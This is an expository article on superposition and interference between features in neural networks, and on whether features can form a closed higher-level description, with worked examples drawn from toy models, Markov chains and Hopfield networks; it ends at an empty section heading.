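# Superposition interference and whether neural network features form a closed description

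## What are features, superposition and a closed description?

Superposition occurs when a layer of an artificial neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a variable that researchers suppose the network represents, such as whether a passage is in French or whether it mentions a dog. It is usually a direction in the space of the layer's activations (the numbers the layer produces for a given input), and it is active on only a few inputs. A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so when a layer has more features than dimensions, some of them must overlap. A readout of one feature then also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active on the same input, an effect called interference.

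Superposition matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's internals how it arrives at its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how single neurons proved to be awkward units for this work and researchers increasingly moved to features instead. An ambitious version of the programme would describe the network in features alone. Such a description may not exist, because overlapping features interfere with one another, and the interference might depend on details visible only at the level of neurons.

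### Inside a transformer layer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. At any depth, the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream.

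A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: it takes something from the residual stream at one token and adds it to the stream at another. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. With $x$ for the vector at one position, and leaving out a normalisation step that rescales it, a layer computes

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x;\ \text{earlier positions}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x'),$$

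$$\mathrm{MLP}(x') = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x' + b_1) + b_2 .$$

Each row of the matrix $W_1$ forms one weighted sum of the entries of $x'$. The function $\sigma$ acts on each sum separately to give the activation of one neuron. In the simplest case, $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero. $W_2$ turns all the neurons' activations into the vector that the MLP adds to the stream. Without the nonlinearity $\sigma$, the two matrices would multiply into a single matrix, and the MLP could compute only a linear map.

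Strictly speaking, neurons exist only inside the MLP, where $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately and so makes the individual coordinates meaningful. The residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match leaves the model's computation unchanged. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons passing information through it. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers therefore contain a hundred neurons for every stream dimension, and the later layers contain as many again.

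### Why features rather than neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer who sees such a neuron fire learns rather little about what the network has detected in the input.

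Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out an explanation that earlier papers had floated. Suppose that the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions,

$$x = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d ,$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$, $w_i$ is its direction, and the number of features $d$ exceeds the number of dimensions. Exact perpendicularity is then out of reach for some of them, but a space of many dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost perpendicular. The price is interference. If two directions of length one have an inner product of 0.1, a feature with value 1 on the first produces a reading of 0.1 along the second, even when the second feature is absent. Sparsity keeps the price low, because features that are rarely active are rarely active together, and a nonlinearity can filter out small false readings.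 Each neuron takes part in many features on this account, which would make it polysemantic.

Small networks trained on synthetic data store features in this way. Based on this, Elhage and colleagues conjectured that real networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser networks that have the same features but no interference. If that were literally true, the imagined larger network would be the feature-level description that interpretability researchers want. The difficulty would be the noise, since interference could make the real network behave differently from the larger one.

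Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. Suppose two features lie along the two axes of a plane, with one neuron per axis. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. The paper therefore defines superposition in terms of feature directions, which must overlap while still allowing a single decoder to recover each feature to within a stated tolerance.

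Training can also favour a polysemantic neuron for reasons unrelated to crowding. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.8. If it fires for two, its activation doesn't distinguish between them, but the loss falls to $\ln 2$, about 0.7, so training to lower the loss favours the neuron that fires for both.

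The other half of the hypothesis, that features are directions, is also an approximation. Barez and colleagues list cases in which a network represents something through a curved surface or across several interacting subspaces, and they conclude that features are directions in some settings but not in others. Researchers also have no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions without committing to one, though they leaned towards calling a feature whatever a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) documents that the wider literature uses the word for a neuron, a direction, an element of a learned dictionary or a node in a circuit diagram.

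### Estimating the features

In a toy network the experimenter chooses the features. In a trained language model nobody knows them, and researchers estimate them, most often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, d_i, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

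Here $d_i$ is the direction of the $i$-th dictionary unit and $z_i$ measures how strongly that unit is active. Training adjusts the dictionary to reduce the squared difference between the two sides, while a penalty on the sum of the $z_i$ pushes most of them to zero. The difference that remains is the reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues trained such dictionaries, with 512 to 131,072 units, on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP with 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 units in detail. Many of its units each responded to a single recognisable kind of text.

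A sparse autoencoder describes a state of the network. It does not describe how one state leads to the next, and tracing that through an MLP is laborious, because a single dictionary direction usually involves a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore trained a dictionary on the step itself. Their transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output:

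$$\mathrm{MLP}(x') \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x' + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the MLP it approximates, but it is much wider, and a sparsity penalty like the autoencoder's keeps most of its units at zero on any one token. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 units each. Dunefsky and colleagues examined a unit in the first layer of the small language model GPT-2 that activates most strongly on the word pieces "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". It seems to detect Eastern European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

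Most papers call these dictionary units features, but it is safer to call them latents and keep "feature" for the variables that the network itself uses. A latent is an estimate of a feature and may be wrong. Dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their latents, according to Barez and colleagues, although the frequent and easily described ones tend to recur. Even a latent that is easy to describe may not match a feature, because a direction can track a property of the text that the network never uses. In a control reported by Shi and colleagues, autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random initial values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are in any deep sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after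 the fact, though they were somewhat encouraged by finding similar latents in different models.

### Closed descriptions

A gas is the standard example of a system that people can describe well while ignoring nearly all of its details. A litre of air holds more than $10^{22}$ molecules, each with a position and a velocity, but an engineer can predict what happens when a piston slowly halves the volume without knowing any of them. Pressure, volume and temperature obey $pV = nRT$, where $n$ is the amount of gas and $R$ is a constant, so if the temperature stays the same, the pressure doubles. *A Law of Emergence* (2025) uses the piston to add the requirement that a worthwhile large-scale variable should respond reliably when someone manipulates it, as well as being useful for passive prediction.

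A description of this kind is closed, meaning that the current values of its variables are enough to predict their next values as well as the full detail would allow. The prediction can be imperfect, as long as the extra detail would not improve it. *Emergence* (2025) puts the same idea in terms of an observer who can predict the large-scale behaviour and would not predict it any better by learning more about the small scale. Closure holds only under certain conditions. In an explosion, for example, the pressure differs from place to place, so three numbers for the whole gas no longer suffice. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas et al., 2024) turns the idea into formal criteria and uses computer programs as its model case, since one can follow what a program does without tracking the electrons in the chip.

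For a neural network, features take the place of pressure and temperature, neurons take the place of molecules, and the passage from one layer to the next takes the place of time. The question is whether we can predict the features at one layer from the features at the previous layer, without looking at the neurons. We have to include the previous layer's features at every token position, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens.

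"Without looking at the neurons" can mean two things, and much of the disagreement about features depends on which one a person has in mind. The first is "without measuring the neurons' current values". The MLP's neurons are a fixed function of the residual stream, so if the features completely determined the vector $x'$, one could rebuild $x'$ from them and apply $W_1$, $\sigma$ and $W_2$ to compute the MLP's output. In this sense, the question is whether the features carry enough information to determine the next state.

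But that procedure uses every weight of every neuron. A stricter reading rules out using those weights and requires a feature-level law, a rule that gives the next layer's features from the current ones and can be stated without writing out the network again. Boyle's law is an example of such a higher-level rule in physics. Robert Boyle found by experiment how the pressure of a gas varies with its volume, long before anyone could derive the result from the motion of molecules. A transcoder is one candidate for a feature-level law, since its own weights replace the MLP's after training, but experiments are needed to show how well the network runs with that replacement.

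The features might form a closed description on one reading but not on the other. They might hold all the information while the only exact rule connecting them has as many terms as the original network. Or a short rule might be right on most inputs but fail when many features are active at once. Experiments on trained models are also harder to interpret because they can measure only latents. If the latents at one layer predict those at the next poorly, the network's features may not form a closed description, or they may form one that the dictionary doesn't capture.

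## When can a higher-level description predict itself?

Suppose a system has three detailed states, A1, A2 and B, and its next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer who cannot tell A1 from A2 records both as "A". If A1 and A2 each lead to B with probability 0.2, the observer's forecast for the next step is the same in either case, so the two-state description, A or B, is closed.

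Now let A2 lead to B with probability 0.6 instead, and suppose that A1 and A2 are equally likely whenever the observer sees A. The best forecast from the coarse record is the average, 0.4. Someone who sees the full detail forecasts 0.2 or 0.6, depending on the state, and does better over the long run. Entropy puts a number on the advantage. For an event of probability $p$ it is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

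which measures the uncertainty of the outcome in bits. It is zero for a certain or impossible event and reaches its maximum of one bit at $p = 0.5$. The coarse observer faces $h(0.4) \approx 0.971$ bits of uncertainty about the next step. With full detail, the average uncertainty is $\tfrac12 h(0.2) + \tfrac12 h(0.6) \approx 0.846$ bits. The difference, about 0.12 bits, is the closure gap: how much better one can predict the next higher-level state after adding the lower-level detail.

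The word "whenever" does some work in that calculation. Here are two systems with the same exit probabilities, where rows give the present state and columns the next one, in the order A1, A2, B:

$$P_{\text{shuffled}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.4 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6\\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_{\text{sticky}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 & 0.2\\ 0 & 0.4 & 0.6\\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

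In the shuffled system, every step that ends in A is equally likely to land in A1 or A2, so the two stay equally likely whatever the observer has seen. In the sticky system, they are equally likely only on entry from B. After that, a long stay in A is evidence for A1, because the system tends to leave A sooner from A2. If it is still in A three steps after entry, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of A1 and the forecast from the coarse record has dropped from 0.4 to 0.24. Full detail would then add only about 0.05 bits, because the past record already supplies part of what the description left out.

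### Informational closure

*Software in the natural world* extends this comparison to other systems and to forecasts of any length. Let $X_t$ be the full state at time $t$ (the micro level) and let $Z_t = f(X_t)$ be the coarse one (the macro level). The function $f$ is a coarse-graining, which may give many detailed states the same value. A change in $Z$ therefore requires a change in $X$, but $X$ can change while $Z$ stays the same. Write $X_{\le t}$ for the whole past of $X$ up to now, and $Z_{t+1:t+L}$ for the next $L$ values of $Z$. The mutual information $I(U;V)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $U$ reduces the entropy of $V$ on average. *Software in the natural world* calls $Z$ informationally closed if

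$$I(Z_{\le t};\, Z_{t+1:t+L}) = I(X_{\le t};\, Z_{t+1:t+L}) \quad \text{for every } L.$$

The left side can never exceed the right, because anyone who knows the past of $X$ can work out the past of $Z$. Subtracting one from the other gives the closure gap in general form:

$$G_L = I(X_{\le t};\, Z_{t+1:t+L}) - I(Z_{\le t};\, Z_{t+1:t+L}) = I(X_{\le t};\, Z_{t+1:t+L} \mid Z_{\le t}).$$

The last expression is the information that the detailed past adds beyond the coarse past. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) states closure as the requirement that this difference be zero at every horizon. In the shuffled system, the difference is 0.12 bits when the system is in A and zero when it is in B, because it always returns to A from B. The system spends five sevenths of its time in A, so the average is about 0.09 bits. The difference is no larger for longer forecasts,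 because the next shuffle erases the earlier detail.

This way of scoring forecasts rewards accurate probabilities, and correct guesses only indirectly. Suppose A1 and A2 led to B with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4. The best single guess would be A in either case, so full detail would never change it. But full detail would still make the probabilities more accurate, so the gap would be positive.

The definition also lets the coarse observer use the whole past of $Z$. Suppose that a system runs through four states in a fixed cycle, $a \to b \to c \to d \to a$, and that the observer records $a$ and $b$ as A, and $c$ and $d$ as B. The record is AABBAABB and so on. If the observer knows only that the current symbol is A, the next is equally likely to be A or B, and knowing the detailed state would add one bit. But the last two symbols together determine the next one, so the level is informationally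 closed. A stricter version of the criterion allows only the present value and requires $I(Z_{t+1}; X_t \mid Z_t) = 0$. The cycle fails this test because the quantity is one bit. Boyle's law passes because it uses only current values. For a neural network, the choice of criterion determines whether a forecast may use the features of earlier layers as well as those of the current one.

### Causal closure

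A second criterion is based on what information about the past is needed to predict the future. Two pasts of a process belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the process's epsilon-machine, the smallest model that predicts the process as well as is possible from its entire past. A series of fair coin tosses has one causal state, because past tosses don't help predict future ones, and the AABB cycle has four.

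Every macro level has two such machines. The epsilon-machine of $Z$ groups the pasts of $Z$ by what they imply for the future of $Z$. The upsilon-machine, which *Software in the natural world* introduces, groups the pasts of $X$ by what they imply for the future of $Z$, so its states show which micro-level differences matter to the macro level. When A1 and A2 share the exit probability 0.2, both machines have two states, A and B. In the shuffled system, the upsilon-machine has three states, but the epsilon-machine still has two.

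The sticky system's upsilon-machine also has three states, but its epsilon-machine has infinitely many. It has one state for B and one for each possible length of stay in A, because every extra step in A changes the forecast. A model restricted to the coarse record can therefore need more states than a model with access to everything, even though it predicts worse.

$Z$ is causally closed when its epsilon-machine and upsilon-machine coincide, so that their states match one to one. Every micro-level difference that affects the future of $Z$ then shows up in $Z$ itself. Setting macro variables is then enough to steer the macro level, regardless of which micro-level state realises them.

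This condition is equivalent to informational closure, although it sounds more demanding because informational closure only compares two quantities of information. If the machines coincide, they carry the same information about the future. For the other direction, suppose that the coarse past predicts as well as the detailed one. Merging two detailed pasts with different forecasts replaces both forecasts with an average, which always loses information (0.12 bits in the example). Since no information is lost here, a coarse past never merges detailed pasts with different forecasts, and each coarse past corresponds to exactly one state of the upsilon-machine. The epsilon-machine merges all coarse pasts that share a forecast, so it has the same states.

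### Computational closure, and why it is weaker

Under the remaining criterion, the macro level $Z$ is computationally closed if its epsilon-machine is a coarse-graining of the epsilon-machine of the micro level $X$. One can then get the epsilon-machine of $Z$ either by coarse-graining the data and building a model of it, or by building a model of the detailed data and merging the model's states.

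Causal closure implies computational closure if the coarse-graining is spatial, meaning that $Z_t$ depends only on the present state $X_t$. Two pasts that give the same forecast for $X$ then also give the same forecast for $Z$, so the states of the upsilon-machine are mergers of the causal states of $X$. Under causal closure, the epsilon-machine of $Z$ has the same states as the upsilon-machine, so computational closure holds. A dictionary that computes its latents from the current activation vector is a spatial coarse-graining.

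The restriction matters, as a series of coin tosses shows. Let $Z_t$ record the latest two tosses. Detail adds nothing to this record, so $Z$ is informationally closed. Its epsilon-machine has two states, because the next record will repeat the latest toss. The tosses themselves have only one causal state, and no merging can turn one state into two. (The example that *Software in the natural world* gives for the same purpose, a copy of $X$ delayed by one step, does not work when $X$ is random, because the present value of $X$ already reveals the next value of the copy. That leaves a positive closure gap.)

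The converse fails even for spatial coarse-grainings. The paper's counterexample, adapted from Pfante and colleagues, has four states. States 1 and 3 lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. The observer records 1 and 2 as A, and 3 and 4 as B. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the record is indistinguishable from tosses of a fair coin. Its epsilon-machine has a single state, which is a coarse-graining of any machine, so the level is computationally closed. But the detailed state determines the next symbol, so the closure gap is one bit, the largest possible with two symbols.

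The shuffled system is a milder case of the same failure. Merging A1 and A2 in its detailed model gives the coarse model, with states A and B, yet the detail still adds 0.12 bits of information about the coarse level's future. A correct macro-level model can therefore be obtained by merging micro-level states and still omit information that helps predict the macro level's future.

### Lumpability

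Probability theorists had studied a closely related question long before. A process is Markovian if its present state is all you need to predict its future, and coarse-graining usually destroys this property. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell's textbook *Finite Markov Chains* is the standard reference for the exceptions. A chain is strongly lumpable under a given coarse-graining if the coarse process is Markovian with the same transition probabilities for every starting distribution, and weakly lumpable if the coarse process is Markovian for at least one.

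A system is strongly lumpable exactly when all the detailed states inside each coarse state have the same total probability of moving to each other coarse state. The system with two exit probabilities of 0.2 meets this condition. The shuffled system doesn't, because its exit probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6, but it is weakly lumpable, because if A1 and A2 start out equally likely, they stay equally likely. If A1 starts out three times as likely as A2, the predicted probability of moving to B on the first step drops from 0.4 to 0.3, although the transition probabilities are the same. The sticky system isn't lumpable in either sense.

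For a stationary chain (one whose statistics do not change over time) that can get from any state to any other and has no fixed period, the difference comes down to a row of conditional entropies, where $H(U \mid V)$ is the uncertainty about $U$ that remains after learning $V$:

$$H(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t) \;\ge\; H(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_{\le t}) \;\ge\; H(Z_{t+1} \mid X_t).$$

The left step is the observer's gain from remembering the coarse past, and the right step is the one-step closure gap. Weak lumpability removes only the left step, while strong lumpability removes both. Detail can therefore improve prediction even when memory does not. In the shuffled system, coarse states before the present one add nothing, but full detail still adds 0.12 bits.

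*Software in the natural world* extends the link to non-Markovian processes by applying lumpability to their causal states, which are always Markovian. Under the same mild conditions, informationally closed levels correspond to strongly lumpable groupings of the causal states of $X$, and computationally closed levels correspond to weakly lumpable ones. Informational closure is therefore more robust, because it depends mainly on how the system moves from state to state. Computational closure also depends on how often the system visits each state, so a small shift in those frequencies can break it.

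Another of the paper's examples shows that a coarse law can seem complete when it is not. The four states of a chain are grouped into pairs, and only the pair is recorded. The last two coarse values predict the next one exactly as well as the entire coarse past, and adding the detailed state one step back does not improve the prediction. About 0.73 bits of uncertainty about the next value remain. Knowing the present detailed state reduces this to 0.55 bits, but an observer with only the coarse record could not discover that this 0.18-bit reduction is possible.

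### Systems with closed levels

Exact closure is rare among arbitrary coarse-grainings, but some familiar models have it. The Ehrenfest model describes $n$ gas molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule chosen at random switches chambers with probability $q$. If $z$ molecules are in the left chamber, $z$ falls by one with probability $qz/n$ and rises by one with probability $q(n-z)/n$. These probabilities are the same whichever $z$ molecules are in the left chamber, so the count is strongly lumpable and informationally closed.

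The Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, comes closer to the subject. Its $n$ neurons are each on ($+1$) or off ($-1$), and its designer chooses the connections so that activity tends to settle into one of several stored patterns. With $p^\mu_i$ for the value of neuron $i$ in pattern $\mu$, the connection weights are $w_{ij} = \frac1n\sum_\mu p^\mu_i p^\mu_j$. Now describe the network only by how well its present state matches each pattern, $Z^\mu_t = \frac1n \sum_i p^\mu_i X^i_t$. The input to neuron $j$ is

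$$\sum_i w_{ij} X^i_t = \sum_\mu p^\mu_j Z^\mu_t ,$$

so the detailed state affects the next step only through the match scores. The scores are informationally closed, and nothing in the derivation requires the patterns to be perpendicular. The result depends, however, on a designer having built the weights out of the patterns, which nobody does for a trained language model.

The closure criteria require the macro variables to carry enough information to predict their own future, but they don't limit how long the rule connecting those variables can be. In the Hopfield case, the match scores carry enough information, but the obvious way to compute the next scores is to work out every neuron's firing probability and add up the results. Sometimes the rule at a closed level does take less computation. In a model of refugee movements discussed in *Software in the natural world*, the computation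 needed to simulate every person grows with the number of people. Under certain conditions, the head counts at each location are closed, and the computation needed to simulate them depends mainly on the number of locations, which is far smaller.

Rosas traces many exactly closed levels to symmetry. Suppose a set of transformations, such as relabelling the molecules, leaves the dynamics of a Markovian system unchanged, meaning that for every transformation $g$, the probability of going from $g\cdot x$ to $g\cdot x'$ equals that of going from $x$ to $x'$. If we group all states that the transformations carry into one another, two states in the same group have the same total probability of moving into any other group, because the transformation that links them only reshuffles the destinations inside that group. This is the test for strong lumpability, so the groups form a closed level. Using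 only some of the transformations gives a finer level, which is also closed.

Rosas tried this on Hopfield networks of 400 neurons that stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. One closed level tracks only the evidence for each letter, and another also tracks whether the letter is reflected. These levels predicted their own state 250 steps later substantially better than random coarse-grainings of the same size. However, random coarse-grainings are easy to beat, and Rosas had put the symmetry into the stored patterns. The theorem helps find closed levels where a system has an exact symmetry, but it gives no reason to expect such a symmetry in trained weights.

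### The lattice of closed levels

A system can have several closed levels at once. In a random walk on a network of tightly knit communities, for example, the walker's exact node is the finest closed level, and its current community is a coarser one. If the communities differ in size, the size of the current community is an even coarser closed level.

The coarse-grainings of any system form a lattice, meaning that they are ordered from fine to coarse and any two have a closest common refinement and a closest common simplification. A system with five states has 52 coarse-grainings, and one with ten states has 115,975. Keeping only the closed levels makes the lattice much smaller. *Software in the natural world* calls this smaller structure a sublattice and treats it as a map of what the system computes at each level.

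Strictly, that claim is too strong. A sublattice contains the common refinement of any two of its members, so recording two closed levels together would always have to give a third closed level. Suppose a state consists of three bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. At each step, coin tosses set the new $a$ and the new $c$, and the new $b$ is 1 exactly when the new $a$ differs from the old $c$. Observed alone, $a$ and $b$ each look like coin tosses, and knowing the full state doesn't improve the forecast of either. Observed together, they differ at the next step exactly when the present $c$ is 1, which cannot be determined from the pair's history. Each bit is closed, but the pair has a gap of one bit. Showing that each feature predicts itself therefore doesn't show that the features together form a closed description. Strongly lumpable levels still form a lattice of their own, because the common simplification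 of two such levels is always strongly lumpable.

A closed level can also be useless. Pure noise is informationally closed, since neither its own past nor anything else helps to predict it. A constant is closed too, and so, at the opposite extreme, is the full state $X$. The paper therefore prefers another lattice, made up of groupings of the causal states. Noise and constants both have a single-state epsilon-machine, so they both sit at the trivial end of this lattice, and two variables that are copies of each other count as one level. A low closure gap therefore means little without evidence that the description captures the behaviour of interest.

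### Where the criteria come from, and what they assume

Informational closure began as a statement about organisms. Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed it in 2006 to express an older idea from systems theory, which *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) loosely paraphrases as being able to describe a system without reference to its environment. The environment had the role that the micro level has here. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) measures the failure of closure by $I(S_{n+1}; E_n \mid S_n)$, the information that the environment $E$ adds about the system's next state $S_{n+1}$. If this is zero, the system's earlier states add nothing either. The reverse does not follow, because the environment can affect the system in ways that the system's history doesn't help to predict.

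Bertschinger and colleagues knew of trivial cases and singled out non-trivial closure, in which the system carries information about its surroundings. *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (Biehl and Kanai, 2020) reports their suggestion that this might capture what it means for one system to model another, whatever its internal structure.

In 2014, Oliver Pfante, Bertschinger and others applied the idea to levels of description, using the stricter one-step form, and compared it with rival criteria. *Object oriented models vs. data analysis* (2015) lists four criteria. Two are informational closure and the Markov property. Another requires that aggregating the states and then observing the upper process gives the same result as observing the micro process and then lumping its states. The last, commutativity, requires that some transition rule at the upper level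 agrees with running the lower level and then aggregating. For spatial coarse-grainings, the results of Pfante and colleagues already implied that informational closure and commutativity are equivalent. The 2024 paper credits them with this, and its own theorem extends the equivalence to non-Markovian processes and to coarse-grainings that use the past.

*Emergence* takes a level to be well defined if it is closed, but the physicist George Ellis argues in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020) that in engineering and biology only several levels taken together are causally closed. Each level may have reliable laws, but other levels set the conditions under which those laws hold. In a computer, for instance, the algorithm determines what happens, so the particle physics is not complete by itself. Ellis wrote before the 2024 paper and uses "causal closure" in a philosophical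 sense, without comparing machines or information. His argument mainly challenges the formal criteria's shared assumption that $X$ contains everything relevant. That assumption is doubtful for a living cell but much safer for a trained network processing a fixed text, because the weights stay fixed and nothing outside intervenes between layers.

The 2024 paper uses the word "causal" under a similar condition. Setting macro variables is guaranteed to control the macro level only if $X$ is fully observed. Otherwise, the causal states are just the best available predictors. Neural networks meet this condition unusually well, because researchers can record and alter every activation. They are a worse fit for the paper's assumption that the process is stationary, because successive layers have different weights. A rule that holds between layers 5 and 6 needn't hold between layers 6 and 7, so researchers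 have to check closure separately at each step.

The proofs also assume that $X$ takes discrete values, and according to the paper, the machines are hard to estimate from data for large systems. Methods exist for finding groupings that are only approximately lumpable, but they work from a table of transition probabilities, whereas a residual stream has thousands of continuous coordinates. In practice, a researcher would have to train one predictor on the features and another on the full activations, then compare their errors. A poorly trained predictor can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

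## What does interference between features do to the next layer?

Because a transformer layer begins by forming weighted sums of its input vector's entries, any overlap between feature directions carries straight over into those sums. To see how much, write the activation vector as $h = Wf$, where the columns of the matrix $W$ are the directions $w_1, \dots, w_d$ of $d$ features in $m < d$ dimensions and $f$ lists the feature values. If every direction has length one, reading feature $i$ along its own direction gives

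$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j .$$

The sum is the interference. Its terms can be positive or negative, so several of them may cancel or pile up.

A neuron in the next MLP takes the dot product of $h$ with its weight vector $u$, so its input is $\sum_j (u \cdot w_j) f_j$. Weights that connect the neuron to one feature therefore also connect it, usually more weakly, to every other feature whose direction isn't orthogonal to $u$. Researchers call these extra connections interference weights when they don't help the model's performance, or harm it. Shi and colleagues add a term to the readout for any part of $h$ that the listed features don't account for, which is the reconstruction error when latents stand in for features. A toy network in which the experimenter supplies the features has no such remainder, so researchers can study interference there on its own.

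### The toy model and its loss

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues squeezes $d$ features into $m$ dimensions and then tries to recover them with the same matrix:

$$\hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W f + b).$$

The entry of $W^\top W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is $w_i \cdot w_j$, so the diagonal entries carry the signal and the off-diagonal entries are interference. The bias $b$ has one learned entry per feature. Training reduces the squared error $\sum_i I_i (f_i - \hat f_i)^2$, averaged over inputs, where the importance $I_i$ is the weight given to errors on feature $i$.

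Without the ReLU and the bias, and with independent features of mean zero and variance one, the average loss is

$$\sum_i I_i \left(1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_i\, (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 .$$

Elhage and colleagues call the first part of the loss "feature benefit". It shrinks as the model gives more features a direction of length one. The second part is the loss from interference. In this linear model, representing more features than there are dimensions is never beneficial.

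The ReLU changes the balance. Adding up the cases in which exactly one feature is active, with value 1, gives

$$\sum_i I_i \left(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 + b_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_i\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_i)^2 .$$

A ReLU zeroes out interference from negative overlaps, and a negative bias lets it also zero out interference from small positive overlaps. Interference can still cause errors when several features are active together.

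For example, suppose two on-off features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$, and each is active independently with probability $p$. Reading them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ is exact unless both are on, in which case $h = 0$ and the readout misses both. The expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing only one feature and always guessing zero for the other gives an expected squared error of $p$, so sharing the dimension is more accurate whenever $p$ is below one half. Shi and colleagues compare the ReLU readout with the best linear readout, which explains only half of each feature's variance however rare the features become, while the ReLU readout explains nearly all of it as $p$ shrinks.

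Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved how large the gain can be in a close variant of the toy model. They dropped the bias and replaced the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube. Cubing turns a reading of 0.1 into 0.001 but leaves a reading of 1 unchanged, so it suppresses interference much as a threshold would. Perpendicular directions can reduce the loss, relative to a network that always outputs zero, by an amount proportional to $pm$. Overlapping directions and a cube can reduce it by an amount proportional to $pm^3$ if there are more than $m^3$ features and $p$ is below roughly $1/m^3$. No choice of weights improves on this by more than a constant factor. With a linear readout, the reduction stays on the order of $pm$ even if the directions overlap.

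### Five features in a plane

When Elhage and colleagues trained the toy model on five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5 percent of the time, the directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an inner product of 0.309 (at length one). Directions two steps apart have an inner product of −0.809. With a bias of −0.31 on every feature, these are the results for some simple inputs:

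| Features active at value 1 | Readings for features 1 to 5 | Output after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5 | 1.00, 1.00, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the model identifies it correctly, but the bias reduces its value to 0.69. Trained models compensate with feature directions somewhat longer than 1. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.447, a lone feature with value 1 comes out as 1, but one with a value below 0.31 comes out as 0.

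Two neighbours also come out right, because each raises the other's reading by about as much as the bias takes away. Features 1 and 3 fail. Their directions add up to

$$h = w_1 + w_3 = 0.618\, w_2 ,$$

so the layer reports feature 2 alone, which is the one feature of the three that is absent. A different readout wouldn't help if feature values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because feature 2 alone at 0.618 produces exactly the same vector. When all five features are active at the same value, the directions sum to zero and the input looks empty.

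Half of the ten possible pairs fail this way. But with features active 5 percent of the time, about 20 percent of inputs have exactly one active feature and only about 2 percent have more, so the arrangement is right on most inputs. The best linear readout of a pentagon is much less useful. For independent features with mean zero, Shi and colleagues' formula gives the same five directions multiplied by 0.4. That cuts the total squared error from 7.5 times the variance of one feature to 3 times, but it shrinks the signal and the interference by the same factor.

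### Many features in many dimensions

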